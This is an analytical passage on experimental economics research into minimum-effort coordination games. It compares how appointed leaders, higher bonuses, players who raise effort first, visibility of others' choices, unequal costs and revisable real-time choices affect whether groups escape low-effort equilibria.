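The experimenters also used the strategy method. Before learning the leader's number, each follower filled in a table with the effort he would choose after each of the five numbers she might pick. The computer then applied the entry that matched her actual number. This gave the researchers a record of how followers would have responded to a leader who behaved differently, which the Kent experiment lacked. People might answer hypothetical questions less carefully than real ones, so the researchers also ran two sessions in which followers responded only to the number they saw. The results were not significantly different.

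### Late leaders

Thirty-five groups played their first ten rounds without a leader. In round 1 their members chose 20 on average, the middle of the scale, but the average group minimum was about 5. By round 10 the minimum was 0 in 32 of the 35 groups. Of those 32, 13 then got a first mover, 14 got a leader who made suggestions, and five continued without a leader.

In round 11, when leaders were introduced, 48 of the 108 people in stuck groups with a new leader raised their effort. Average effort reached 15.6 with a first mover and 13.0 with suggestions. Some of this increase was a restart effect, the tendency of players to try again whenever a new part of an experiment begins. Average effort also rose in the five groups without a leader, but only to about 4.5. Dong and colleagues conclude that leaders raised effort beyond the restart effect, but the evidence is thin because there were only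 five groups for comparison.

The group minimum hardly moved, so the people who tried again mostly lost money. If the minimum had stayed at 0 in all these groups, players with an average effort of 14 would have averaged about 129 points for the round instead of the safe 200. By rounds 13 to 20, average effort was back within two points of its level before the leaders came. All 27 stuck groups with a leader were at 0 in round 20. The three groups that had never fallen to low effort stayed at their own levels to the end.

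None of the 13 stuck groups with a first mover made a lasting recovery, but the sample is small. If a first mover gave each stuck group a one-in-five chance of lasting recovery, an experiment with 13 groups would still show no such recoveries about one time in eighteen.

### Early leaders

The 28 groups with a leader from the start did better, though their members did not begin with higher effort. In round 1, leaders chose 21 on average, about the same as players without a leader, and followers chose 20. But followers tended to pick numbers close to their own leader's, so efforts within a group were more alike, and the average minimum was 10.7, compared with 5.1 in groups without a leader. The Kent groups had also gained from better matching in round 1, before effort rose.

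By round 10 the minimum was above 0 in nine of these 28 groups, five with a first mover and four with suggestions. Only three of 35 groups without a leader managed this. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in forty. A minimum of 10 would be enough to count, but the successful groups seem to have done much better than that. The average minimum over all 28 groups stayed at around 10. If it was still there in round 10, the nine groups above 0 must have averaged about 30, so groups tended either to do rather well or to end up at 0.

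The experimenters then removed the leaders, and the gains began to disappear immediately. In round 11, 29 people raised their effort and 9 lowered it, and average effort rose. But the average minimum fell, because the lowest choice sets a group's minimum, and a few people can lower it even when many others raise their effort. Only six of the nine groups still had a minimum above 0 in that round, and only five did in round 20. From round 12 on, groups that once had a leader behaved much like groups that had never had one.

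Having a leader made no significant difference to players' earnings. Over the twenty rounds, players in groups that had a leader at some point averaged 191 points a round, and players in groups that never had one averaged 183. Anyone could have earned 200 a round by choosing 0 every time. The students earned £9.63 on average, while a student who always chose 0 would have earned £10.

### Preventing failure and reversing it

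Early leaders succeeded in nine of 28 new groups and late leaders in none of 27 stuck groups, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. The stuck groups had already failed, while some of the new groups would have stayed above 0 without a leader. Judging by the groups that had no leader, that would be two or three of the 28. Early leaders therefore saved six or seven of the roughly 26 groups that would otherwise have fallen to 0, or about a quarter. At the same rate, late leaders would have rescued about seven of the 27 stuck groups.

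Under these payoffs, then, a leader could sometimes keep a group from falling to low effort but could not bring it back up. The payoffs, the kind of leader and the number of rounds were the same in both cases, but members of a stuck group had already seen one another choose 0, usually many times.

### Followers who match and followers who never follow

The followers' tables show how the history of low effort affected their choices. Two patterns were much more common than the rest. Some followers, whom I will call matchers, entered at least the leader's number in every row. Dong and colleagues include followers who went above her number in this group because they may have wanted to teach her to aim higher. Others, whom I will call refusers, entered 0 in every row.

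Matchers outnumbered refusers at first, but refusers became more common in every condition. In stuck groups with a suggesting leader, the share of followers who would have answered a suggestion of 40 with 0 rose from about 30 per cent in round 11 to about 75 per cent by round 20. Matchers became rarer in all groups except those that had a first mover from the start, where their share held roughly steady.

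Very few refusals are enough to make high effort a bad choice. Under the harsh schedule, a leader does worse by choosing 40 than 0 if more than about 6 per cent of followers refuse to match her, even if the rest do. A follower does worse by matching her if more than about 9 per cent of the other followers refuse. If 30 per cent of followers answer a 40 with 0, a leader who chooses 40 expects about 82 points, and a follower who matches her expects about 118. Either would get 200 for certain by choosing 0.

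A matcher who meets a refuser pays for the effort and gets nothing back, so he has good reason to become a refuser himself. Dong and colleagues tested this for first movers by counting how many of the other three group members each follower had just seen at 0. The more zeros he had seen, the likelier he was to refuse in the next round and the less likely to match. Their coefficients for the second round with a leader allow a rough calculation for a typical follower in a late-leader group who had not been a refuser until then:

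| Others seen at 0 in the last round | Chance that he becomes a refuser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 36% |

A typical follower who had refused in the previous round had about a 75 per cent chance of refusing again, even if they had seen no zeros.

This process explains why groups whose first mover arrived late did worse than groups that had one from the start, even though their followers were not noticeably less willing to match her in round 11 than new followers were in round 1. If anything, slightly more of them were matchers. Slightly more were also refusers, though that difference was too small to be statistically significant. The extra refusers chose zero, which discouraged some of the matchers, and within a few rounds the two kinds of group were far apart. Ten bad rounds seem to have made a few people in each pool give up, but most people in stuck groups were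 ready to try again.

The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had controlled how many zeros followers saw. A follower who sees many zeros may also differ in other ways from one who sees none, for instance because his leader also chose 0. The regression accounts for the follower's own previous strategy, but it can't rule out every other difference.

### First movers and suggestions

In round 1, leaders who suggested a number suggested 30 on average but chose 21 on average themselves. Six of the 14 early leaders of this kind did not choose the number they had suggested. Their followers chose the suggested number more often than the leaders did, with 29 of 42 choosing it exactly. Over ten rounds, these leaders suggested 22.6 on average and chose 14.8, while their followers chose 16.8.

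In the first round, followers responded about as strongly to a suggestion as to a first mover's real choice, but they learned to give the real choice more weight. In rounds 2 to 10, they chose about 5 points higher when the leader had committed to a number than when she had only suggested the same number. This fits the theory that a binding choice gives followers at least as strong a point to settle on as a suggestion does.

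The two kinds of leader still got about the same results because their strengths and weaknesses offset each other. First movers had more responsive followers but chose lower numbers, since their choices were binding. Leaders who made suggestions named higher numbers, but followers believed them less. In the Virginia and Texas experiment, where the payoffs made it much less costly to keep one's word, leaders who made suggestions contributed about as much as their followers.

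### What a high choice would have earned

Dong and colleagues used every follower's full table from the first round with a leader to calculate what a leader could expect to earn from each number she might choose. For each number, they worked out the lowest choice to expect among three randomly drawn followers, and from that her expected payoff. They also calculated the expected payoff of a follower who matches the leader while two other randomly drawn followers choose according to their tables.

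The best choice was 0 in every condition, for both leaders and followers. Following the leader only part of the way did not help either.

The most attractive of these gambles was to match a leader's 10 in groups that had a leader from the start. Their working paper puts a follower's expected payoff from doing so at 191.67 points. Choosing 10 pays 150 points if anyone stays at 0 and 210 if nobody does, so the figure implies a chance of about 69 per cent that neither of the other two followers would stay at 0. That works out at five followers in six who would go along with a 10. The remaining one in six is too many for this game, because a leader who chose 10 with three followers like these would expect only about 185 points.

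As at Kent, looking at a single round makes a bold choice seem worse for the leader than it was. If she chooses 40 in round 1 and it fails, she loses 200 points and can go back to 0. If it succeeds and the group stays at 40, she gains 40 points in each of ten rounds. If she cares only about her own earnings, she should try it when she thinks the chance of lasting success is better than one in three. The corresponding chance at Kent was one in eleven, because a failed attempt there lost much less relative to what success would bring. Five of the 14 early first movers had a group above 0 in round 10, so an early attempt may have been close to a fair bet for them. It was a bad bet for late leaders, none of whose attempts produced a lasting recovery.

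### Whether leaders or followers were at fault

Cartwright and colleagues attributed the limited success of leaders at Kent mainly to the leaders, who did not choose high numbers often enough. Dong and colleagues mainly blamed followers, because there were too many refusers for any positive effort to be profitable. They added that some leaders contributed to the failure by ignoring their own suggestions, but concluded that it was collective, since nobody could have expected to earn more by acting differently alone.

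The group-by-group counts support that mixed verdict. In the leader's first round, a different choice by the leader would have raised the group minimum in 22 of the 58 groups that had one. In 29 groups, the leader chose a higher number than her lowest follower. A group can be in both counts. For example, if the lowest follower chooses 0 unless he sees a 40, a leader who chooses 20 has gone above him but could have raised the minimum by choosing 40.

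A leader of one of those 22 groups can be blamed only in hindsight, though, because she did not know which kind of group she had, and a higher number would have lost her money on average across all the groups. The leaders also predicted their followers well. The experimenters paid each leader 20 extra points whenever she correctly guessed the lowest effort her followers would choose, and after a few rounds the leaders' guesses, their own efforts and the actual minimum were almost the same. A leader who chose 0 by then was mostly responding to the low effort she correctly expected from her followers.

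Part of the disagreement comes from looking at averages in one case and at individuals in the other. Cartwright and colleagues used their regression to predict what would happen after a first-round minimum of 1 if later leaders chose 7. With volunteer leaders, followers would choose 4 on average in round 2, 6 in round 3 and 7 from then on. With randomly chosen leaders, the recovery would be a round quicker. Very few of the Kent groups with leaders that had fallen to the lowest effort returned to 7, partly because their leaders did not keep choosing 7. The prediction also describes a typical follower, but the group minimum depends on the least willing one, so one follower can keep the group at low effort even if the other two behave as the regression predicts.

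The payoffs matter as well. Under the mild schedule used at Kent, choosing 7 becomes a losing bet for a leader when more than about one follower in five refuses to go along, compared with about one in seventeen at Nottingham. The same mixture of followers could therefore make choosing 7 a reasonable gamble at Kent and a hopeless one at Nottingham, so leaders who held back would deserve more of the blame at Kent. Even there, randomly chosen leaders who picked 7 came out slightly behind.

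Cartwright's explanation of why leaders hold back is closer to Dong and colleagues' view than his paper's conclusion is. He says in the University of Kent's account of the study that a leader who works hard and is let down by a team member has "lost on two counts", and so may not work hard to begin with. If so, leaders hold back because they expect some follower to hold back, and rewarding leaders for their own performance, as he suggests, would protect them when a follower does.

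Neither experiment tested whether a leader can succeed by persistently setting a good example. At Kent, the role moved between players. The Nottingham leaders kept it for ten rounds, but they adjusted their choices to the group's last minimum instead of persisting. When that minimum was 10 points lower, the leader's next choice was about 9 points lower. A cleaner test would have a computer play a leader who chooses 40 every time. The followers' tables suggest that this leader would struggle to raise the group's effort, since refusers had already said they would answer a 40 with 0, but some of them might change their minds after seeing several in a row.

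### One bad round and a settled history

The two experiments also differ in what counts as recovery. At Kent, a single round at the bottom counted as failure, and a single later round at 5 counted as recovery. At Nottingham, the stuck groups had played ten rounds together and ended at the bottom. A few of them rose above 0 briefly after the leader arrived, as the small increase in the average minimum in round 11 shows. A test that required only one better round might have counted these as partial recoveries, but the gains had disappeared by round 20.

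Players learn little from one bad round, because a single cautious player can cause it. Ten rounds of falling effort are much stronger evidence of what these particular people will do, and each player knows that the other three have seen it too.

The Kent data hint that this shared evidence matters, and not just the disappointment of having failed before. Half of the Kent groups with leaders consisted of people who had already played ten rounds without a leader, usually with poor results. As Dong and colleagues point out in their working paper, the experimenters had reshuffled the groups before the games with leaders, so the members had no history of failure with each other. Cartwright and colleagues found no sign that the order of the games affected the results, so people who had failed with one group seem to have been willing to start again with another.

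That comparison is inconclusive because the Kent players also had the milder payoffs. The missing experiment would either let groups fail for ten rounds under the mild payoffs and then give them a first mover, or reshuffle stuck groups under the harsh payoffs when the leader arrives. The speeches that Weber and colleagues studied came after only two or three rounds, too early to consider the groups stuck.

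Whether a leader's effect lasts may also depend on what players can see of past play. Cartwright and colleagues describe a 2009 conference paper by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, who studied groups of ten in which the member with the highest test score always moved first. Groups improved at once whether or not they could see earlier minimums, but the improvement lasted only if they could. Those groups had a leader and a good start, so the record they saw was encouraging. The Nottingham players saw even more detail, but in stuck groups most of it was zeros.

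### Leaders who can send more than a number

Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2015) studied groups stuck at low effort under the harsh schedule in *Legitimacy, Communication, and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, where "turnaround" means moving a group from a bad equilibrium to a better one. They compared leaders who could write messages in their own words with an increase in the reward for coordinating, and randomly chosen leaders with leaders elected by their followers. Everything they tried moved groups toward better equilibria. Messages worked better than higher rewards, and elected leaders improved their groups' results significantly more than random ones did.

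The elected leaders did better because they wrote more messages that bore on performance, and the vote seems to have mattered mainly by leading them to write those messages. This makes it less likely that the Nottingham leaders failed just because they were picked at random, since randomly picked leaders also helped in the turnaround game. More likely, they failed because they could communicate only through a single number. A leader who can write can explain that everybody gains 40 points if all four choose 40, ask the others to try it in the same round, and urge them to keep going if one person slips. When a first mover chooses 40, her followers see only the number, and a follower who doubts the other two learns nothing about them except that they saw it too.

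## Players who raise effort first without being given the role

In a group that plays many rounds together, any player can lead without being given the role, by raising effort while the others are still low. All the players choose at once, so the others see that choice only after the round ends and can follow it only in the next. The best evidence on such players comes from the turnaround game, which Brandts and Cooper designed to test whether better pay can lift a group out of low effort. They present it in *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2006.

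### Higher pay for stuck groups

Brandts and Cooper had 58 groups of four students in Barcelona and Cleveland play thirty rounds. Each group stayed together, and after every round its members saw all four efforts, ranked and without names. For the first ten rounds every group played on the harsh schedule, with a bonus of 6 points per unit of group minimum. From round 11 the researchers raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 points in 48 groups and left it at 6 in the other ten.

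By round 10 the group minimum was 0 in 45 of the 58 groups. In 43 of these, at least two players had chosen 0, so no player could have raised the minimum alone.

Of the 45 stuck groups, 38 got a higher bonus, and their average effort jumped from 8 to 24. In round 20, all four players chose 40 in 15 of these groups, the minimum was still 0 in 11, and it was in between in the other 12. In the ten groups whose bonus stayed at 6, the average minimum did not change. Their members tried again when the experimenters paused the game after round 10, and average effort rose from 9 to 16, but it was back to 9 by round 15.

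Better pay without an appointed leader therefore helped much more than an appointed leader without better pay had helped the stuck groups at Nottingham, which had the same schedule and feedback.

The potential rule did not predict these recoveries. Under the rule, a group of four ends up at the highest effort only if the benefit-cost ratio is above 4, and even a bonus of 14 gives a ratio of only 2.8.

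### What an early riser loses while waiting

In all 38 groups, at least one player raised effort by 20 or more in round 11, which Brandts and Cooper call a strong response. Groups with more strong responders had higher minimum effort by round 20, though the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Small increases by everybody helped much less. The average minimum in round 20 was 20.0 in groups where two players had raised their effort at all, 23.8 where three had and 23.5 where all four had. The minimum in round 11 was also a poor predictor. The 15 groups still at 0 in that round averaged 22.7 by round 20, while the 17 groups that had reached 10 averaged 19.4. So a group could appear to have failed in that first round and still recover, provided that the players who raised their effort early did not give up.

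A player who goes to 40 while anyone else stays at 0 earns nothing that round, whatever the bonus, instead of the safe 200 points. Once all four are at 40, each earns more than 200, and how much more depends on the bonus. The last column gives the longest the first mover can wait at 40 in a ten-round block without ending up worse off than if she had stayed at 0, assuming the others eventually all join her in the same round.

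| Bonus per unit of group minimum | Loss per round of waiting | Gain per round once all choose 40 | Longest wait that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 40 | 1.7 rounds |
| 8 | 200 | 120 | 3.8 rounds |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 5.0 rounds |
| 14 | 200 | 360 | 6.4 rounds |

With T rounds left, a player who raises effort first at least breaks even if the others take no more than (1 − c/b) × T rounds to follow, where c/b is the break-even chance from the one-round game. If she doubts that they will ever follow, she has to give up sooner. She loses less while waiting if the others raise their effort part of the way. For example, with a bonus of 14 and a group minimum of 10, a player at 40 earns 140 points, 60 fewer than the safe amount.

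The chance she needs in a single round also falls as the bonus rises. At a bonus of 14 points, she needs a 5/14 chance that all three others will raise their effort with her, or about 71 per cent for each. Brandts and Cooper give 5/11 and 76 per cent, and Brandts (2009) repeats these figures in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, a plain-language account of the research, but they look like an arithmetic slip.

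The players who raised effort early succeeded because many laggards caught up. Players who had hardly reacted in round 11 often raised their effort sharply in the next few rounds, after seeing someone already at 40. Brandts and Cooper tried to reproduce this with several models of how people learn in games, including one with forward-looking players, but all of them failed because the simulated laggards stayed low until the simulated leaders gave up. Real laggards seem to have worked out that following would pay over the remaining rounds, even if it might not in the next one.

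### Small, large and temporary bonuses

A larger bonus did not work better. All four players were at 40 in round 20 in 7 of the 24 stuck groups with a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of the 14 with a bonus of 8 or 10. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six, but Brandts and Cooper think the largest bonus's weak results are too consistent to dismiss. Among all groups whose bonus stayed the same from round 11 on, the average minimum over the last ten rounds was 28.6 with a bonus of 8, 36.5 with 10 and 22.8 with 14. Brandts and Cooper speculate that players who already earned a lot may not have bothered to look for more.

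They conclude that the bonus works mainly as a signal to start, because everybody hears of it at the same moment and knows that the others have heard. They see the same effect in the recovery of Continental Airlines in the 1990s, described in a case study by Knez and Simester. A late plane ties up gates and crews that other flights need, so no single team could make the airline punctual. An incentive plan that covered everyone gave each team a reason to expect more effort from the rest.

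This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The smallest increase, from 6 to 8, tripled the gain from reaching the top and more than doubled how long a player who raised effort early could wait for the others and still profit. The control groups show that a pause without a change in pay is not enough. An increase from 6 to 6.1 would better test whether the announcement matters more than the money, but Brandts and Cooper did not try one.

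They tested whether the bonus has to last by cutting it after round 20, from 14 to 10 in nine groups and from 14 to 6 in ten others. Ten of these 19 groups had the same minimum in round 29 as in round 20. The average minimum rose in the groups whose bonus fell only to 10.

The return to 6 restored the schedule under which most players had done badly at the start. Eight of those ten groups had a minimum above 0 in round 20. Two of the eight stayed at 40 to the end, with no player changing effort. In the other six, at least one player dropped below the old minimum in round 21. Two of these six recovered because the players who had not dropped held their effort steady until the others came back. In the four that did not recover, at least one of the players who had held steady in round 21 lowered their effort in round 22. So a group that has reached high effort may still need somebody to bear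 a loss for a few rounds when one member lowers effort.

Whether the bonus has a lasting effect may depend on how it is paid. Brandts and Cooper paid more for every step up in the group minimum. Feri and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Hamman, Rick and Weber, who paid a bonus only if the minimum passed a threshold. In that experiment, effort stayed high only while the bonus was in place.

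In the ten control groups, the bonus rose to 14 only after twenty rounds at 6. As many players raised their effort at first as in the groups that had waited ten rounds, but they lowered it sooner when the others didn't follow, and the average minimum ended up slightly lower. The effect was small, and Brandts and Cooper describe their evidence for it as weak.

### Early risers whom nobody can see

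All of these groups saw every member's effort. Brandts and Cooper tested how much that mattered in *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (2004, published in *Experimental Economics* in 2006) by running the turnaround game with two kinds of feedback. In 19 groups, the bonus was 6 for ten rounds and 10 for the next twenty. Nine groups saw all four efforts after each round, and ten saw only the group minimum.

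The two kinds of group behaved alike for ten rounds, and their average minimums rose by about the same amount when the bonus went up in round 11. After that, the minimum kept climbing in groups where players could see everything, but in groups where they saw only the minimum, it stopped rising in round 12 and individual efforts began to fall.

When players see only the group minimum, laggards can't follow an early riser's example, and early risers can't see one another. Suppose a player in a group of four raises her effort to 40 and learns that the minimum is still 0. If she had thought each of the other three equally likely to rise or stay at 0, there is now a 43 per cent chance that only one of them stayed and a 57 per cent chance that two or three did. With full feedback she would know how many. If only one stayed, she may well wait for him, and if all three did, she should probably stop.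 Without full feedback, she will sometimes give up on a group in which only one other player was still at 0.

The data point to this second loss. Players above their group's minimum cut their effort in the following round under both kinds of feedback, but the average cut was 75 per cent larger when they could see only the minimum. Players at the minimum raised their effort slightly, by about as much in either case. That does not quite prove that laggards ignored the example, because the laggards include everyone in a group that has settled on one effort, even in a group at 40, where nobody can go higher. More groups with full feedback reached 40, which would hide some of the laggards' response.

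Leaders at Kent also learned only the group minimum after each round. A leader who chose 7 and saw the minimum stay at 1 was in the same position as the players who raised their effort early, which may partly explain why so few leaders kept choosing 7.

Brandts and Cooper report average changes in effort, not how many rounds the early risers held out, so their study doesn't show whether these players gave up before the break-even point. With a bonus of 10 and twenty rounds still to play, a player could have waited up to ten rounds before reaching that point. Average effort began to fall in the very next round, which suggests that many waited far less than that.

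The other 20 groups had a bonus of 10 from the start, which was cut to 6 after round 20. The cut did little damage under either kind of feedback. Oddly, with full feedback, groups that began with a bonus of 10 ended up at lower effort under that bonus than groups that had first spent ten rounds failing with a bonus of 6. This supports the idea of a signal better than the comparison of bonus sizes does, because both sets of groups had the same payoffs and only one set had just seen them improve.

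### Players with unequal costs

If effort is cheap for one member of a group, she looks like the natural person to go first. Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006), in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, expected exactly this and found something else. They had 80 groups of four at the University of Valencia play thirty rounds, with a bonus of 8 for the first ten and 14 for the rest. The cost of a unit of effort averaged 7 points in every group, but the researchers spread it differently:

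- all four players at 7 (19 groups)
- one at 1 and three at 9 (20 groups)
- two at 5 and two at 9 (21 groups)
- three at 5 and one at 13 (20 groups)

Players knew all four costs in their group but not which player had which cost. By round 10 the minimum effort was 0 in every group with unequal costs and in 16 of the 19 groups with equal costs. This is hardly surprising, because a player whose effort costs 9 loses by working for a bonus of 8.

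The table shows what each type of player risked by going to 40 after the bonus rose, and how many raised their effort by at least 20 in round 11. The second column shows how likely each of the other three players must be to raise their effort for the move to be profitable on average in a single round.

| Cost of effort, and others in the group with the same cost | Chance needed of each other player | Loss per round at 40 if the minimum is 0 | Gain per round if all choose 40 | Share who rose by 20 or more |
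|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | 41% | 40 | 520 | 50% |
| 5, one | 71% | 200 | 360 | 43% |
| 5, two | 71% | 200 | 360 | 55% |
| 7, three | 79% | 280 | 280 | 63% |
| 9, one | 86% | 360 | 200 | 57% |
| 9, two | 86% | 360 | 200 | 68% |
| 13, none | 98% | 520 | 40 | 40% |

Players who had an effort cost of 9 and shared it with two others in their group were the most likely to raise their effort, although they risked nine times as much as the player whose effort cost 1. Players with the same cost were also more likely to raise their effort when more of the group shared that cost. In a regression, the number of others with the same cost had a significant effect in round 11, but cost itself did not. Brandts and colleagues guess that people may find it easier to predict others who face the same payoffs, or that sharing a cost may create some fellow feeling.

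Once effort began to rise, cost did matter, mostly for the players who had to follow. In rounds 12 to 20, players at or below the others' minimum raised their effort by an average of 2.7 points a round if it cost them 1, and by 1.2 points if it cost them 13. Low-cost players were thus better followers than leaders. In the groups with costs of 1, 9, 9 and 9, the three high-cost players raised their effort first, and the low-cost player soon went above them. Where one player had a cost of 13, the three low-cost players raised their effort first, the high-cost player lowered his in round 12, and the others came down to his level.

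In rounds 11 to 20, the average minimum effort was 19.1 in groups with equal costs and 18.6 in groups with one low-cost player, compared with 12.6 with two low-cost players and 12.7 with three. These differences were modest and only weakly significant, and they mostly disappeared after the experimenters paused the game at round 20.

The experiment can't show whether people give less weight to an example set by someone whose effort costs less. Players saw the four efforts without names or costs, so nobody knew whether an effort of 40 came from the player who risked 40 points or from one who risked 360.

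It gives the clearest count of how many players need to raise effort early to lift a group. The average minimum effort in round 20 was 4.0 in groups where no player had raised effort by 20 or more in round 11. It was 8.0 with one such player, 10.9 with two, 24.1 with three and 27.0 with all four. A player who raised effort early and alone usually lost money.

Players who raised their effort first were not very patient either. In rounds 12 to 20, players above the others' minimum lowered their effort by about 6 points a round on average. If they had all been at 40, and each had either stayed there or dropped to 0, about 15 per cent would have given up each round and fewer than half would have lasted five rounds. Many were at lower efforts, so the same average drop implies that they gave up sooner. A player with a cost of 7 could have waited ten of the twenty rounds and still broken even, so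 most who gave up early did so well before waiting had stopped being worthwhile, unless they no longer believed that the others would follow.

### Volunteers who choose more than they expect from others

A player who raises effort may be leading, or may simply be wrong about what the others will do. To tell these apart, Feri and colleagues asked 248 students in Innsbruck to write down, in each of thirty rounds, the lowest effort they expected from the other three members of their group, and paid them for accurate guesses. Anyone who then chose an effort above their own guess expected to lose money in that round.

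Students regularly raised effort first without being given the role. Efforts ranged from 110 to 170, and in the first five rounds they averaged 6 to 10 points above the students' guesses about others' effort. Those guesses were accurate to within about 3 points on average, so overoptimism can't explain the gap. The gap narrowed over the next five rounds and widened again whenever the cost of effort rose or fell. It was significant in a rank test in every round except the last, when no one could follow in a later round. This is good evidence that the extra effort was meant to influence the others.

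Leading cost little here. Each unit of effort cost 0.5 or 0.1 of what a unit of the group minimum paid, and with 61 possible effort levels, a player could go slightly above the others instead of making one large jump. Choosing 8 units above the minimum cost 4 points at the higher effort cost and less than 1 point at the lower.

When the cost fell from 0.5 to 0.1 in round 11, the average minimum rose from 139.8 to 150.9 in groups that saw every effort, and from 132.9 to 150.6 in groups that saw only the minimum. It stayed at about that level when the cost went back up after round 20. Players who raised effort first could evidently succeed under these conditions even when others couldn't see their choices, which limits what one can conclude from the failures in Brandts and Cooper's study. Success was easier in Innsbruck because the benefit-cost ratio rose to 10 rather than 2, and because most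 groups had not been stuck at the bottom. Hiding individual efforts did slow groups that began with a high cost, and it reduced the number of groups reaching the top among those that began with a low cost.

Students who said they trusted strangers went above their guesses by 6.8 points on average, compared with 4.3 for the rest. Those who did better on a short reasoning test went above by 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 for those who did worse. Risk aversion made no clear difference. In the groups that never reached the highest effort level, the volunteers kept trying for many rounds and stopped towards the end of each block.

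### Growing a group that is already at the top

Weber's groups began as pairs and added newcomers until they had twelve players. They avoided the climb from low effort, so nobody had to take a loss by choosing high first. Under the mild schedule, each of twelve strangers choosing at once needs to be about 94 per cent sure of every other player before choosing 7. A member of a group already at 7, who trusts the people he has been playing with, needs to be only 50 per cent sure of the one newcomer. The newcomer can see from the record that everybody chose 7.

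The record in Weber's experiment held only the group minimums, and that kind of feedback made the players who raised effort early in Brandts and Cooper's experiment give up. The two results are compatible because a minimum of 7 means that every player chose 7, while a minimum of 0 or 1 reveals almost nothing about the other players and so hides the few who are trying to lift the group.

Players in a growing group still need patience. If a newcomer to a group of eleven chooses 1 while the rest choose 7, each of the eleven earns $1.20 less that round than if the newcomer had also chosen 7. Those who stay at 7 after that are like the early risers in the turnaround game, but have more people to wait for. Most of Weber's groups ended below 7 even when newcomers had seen the record, so their members either did not hold out or did not hold out long enough.

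## Choices the group can watch and revise before they bind

In the turnaround game, a player who raised effort early paid for it in every round until the others followed. The risk would be smaller if she could show high effort before it counted, see who followed, and lower it again if too few did. Experimenters have tried several versions of this, which differ mainly in when a visible choice starts to cost money.

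### A minute to change one's mind

Deck and Nikiforakis (2011), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, had 180 students at Chapman University play ten rounds in fixed groups of six. Efforts ran from 1 to 7, and each player earned, in dollars,

0.60 + 0.25 × (group minimum) − 0.10 × (own effort).

The benefit-cost ratio was 2.5. A player who chose 1 was sure of 75 cents. If everyone in the group chose 7, each player earned $1.65, but a player who chose 7 in a group with a minimum of 1 earned 15 cents.

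Each round lasted sixty seconds. Everybody started at 1 and could move up or down as often as they liked, but only their effort when the time ran out counted. In ten groups, players could watch the current efforts of all five others. In another ten, the players formed a circle and each saw only the efforts of the two people next to them. In the last ten, players saw no one else's effort during the round. After each round, players in all three conditions learned everyone's final effort, so any advantage of the live view is relative to groups that also got full feedback.

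| | No live view | Two neighbours | All five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average group minimum, all rounds | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Average group minimum, rounds 6–10 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Effort above the minimum, whole group, per round | 8.1 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Earnings per player | $8.59 | $10.00 | $12.37 |
| Groups that reached the top effort | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Groups with a full view had a significantly higher average minimum than groups with no live view. Their lead over groups that saw only neighbours just missed the usual significance threshold, even with one-sided tests, which are easier to pass. Seeing two neighbours did not significantly raise the minimum. The count of groups at the top is weaker evidence, since a gap of eight to five would arise by chance about one time in three.

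The groups with no live view did surprisingly well. In Weber's count, none of the ten groups of six had a minimum of 7 in the fifth round. The higher benefit-cost ratio and the full feedback after each round probably both helped, which left less room for the live view to improve results.

### How a visible, revisable choice helps the first mover

In one group whose members could all see everyone's choices, five of the six players were at 7 within eleven seconds of the start of the first round. The sixth stayed at 1, and by the twentieth second many of the others had begun to lower their choices. The same thing happened in rounds 2 and 3. In round 4 the sixth player moved up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group stayed at 7 for the rest of the experiment.

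This group wasted no effort in any round, so all the players who raised their choices in the first three rounds, when the attempts failed, lowered them again before they became binding. If their first choices had been final, each of the five would have lost 60 cents a round, a total of $1.80, before the sixth player joined them.

A player who irrevocably chooses 7 in this game needs a 40 per cent chance that all five others will do the same, which means being about 83 per cent sure of each. If she can still lower her choice, she needs far less confidence, because she can try 7 for a few seconds and see whether the others choose it too.

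The others can also raise their choices in response to the first mover within the same round, and each one who does makes it easier for the rest. A player who sees four others at 7 has only one person's intentions left to guess, provided the four stay there.

Finally, the screen shows how many players are holding out. When five players are at 7 and one is at 1, the holdout can see that he alone is keeping everyone, himself included, from earning 90 cents more. The other five can see that they are waiting for only one person, though they don't know who. At Kent, players learned only the group minimum, so neither the holdout nor the others could have known this.

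When a group with a full view rose from its lowest minimum to full effort, it took at most three rounds. Some groups without a live view also reached full effort, but only gradually.

### When players see only their neighbours

A player who can see two neighbours has to guess about three people instead of five. In theory, this lowers the confidence he needs in each of them from about 83 to 74 per cent. Information could also travel around the circle, since each neighbour's effort partly reflects that of the next player along. Deck and Nikiforakis therefore expected these groups to do at least as well as those with no live view, and probably somewhat better.

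They attribute the disappointing result to the ambiguity of a neighbour's high effort. She may be choosing 7 because her other neighbour is also at 7, or because she is trying to coax up one who is still at 1. A player who can't see the other neighbour's choice can't tell which. The second explanation becomes more likely after a few failures, so the same high choice is less encouraging in a group with a bad history.

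A full view also means everyone sees the same six numbers and knows the others see them. Deck and Nikiforakis compare this with an experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, in which people who had finished a minimum-effort game left advice for the players who replaced them. The advice worked best when everyone received it and knew that the others had too.

Seeing their neighbours' choices helped groups in the circle waste significantly less effort above the minimum than groups with no live view. But their minimum was hardly higher, so their earnings did not rise significantly.

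### What goes wrong when nothing binds

Being able to revise her choice protects the first mover, but it also makes her example less reliable. Until the last second, the effort on the screen is only what a player intends to choose. Nobody has time to react to a change made in that last second, so the players are in effect choosing simultaneously, and all seven equilibria are still possible.

A player drops only because he fears that someone else will. Dropping from 7 to 1 costs him 90 cents if no one else drops and saves him 60 cents if someone does.

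These fears did bring groups down. In the fourth round, one circle group had all six players at 7 with three seconds to go. One player then lowered his effort, both his neighbours reacted, and then their neighbours did. By the end, four players had fallen to 1, a fifth was on the way down, and the sixth, who sat farthest from the player who started the fall, had no time to move. With a minimum of 1, anyone left at 7 earned 15 cents. The group nearly reached the top again in rounds 5 and 9 but failed in a similar way.

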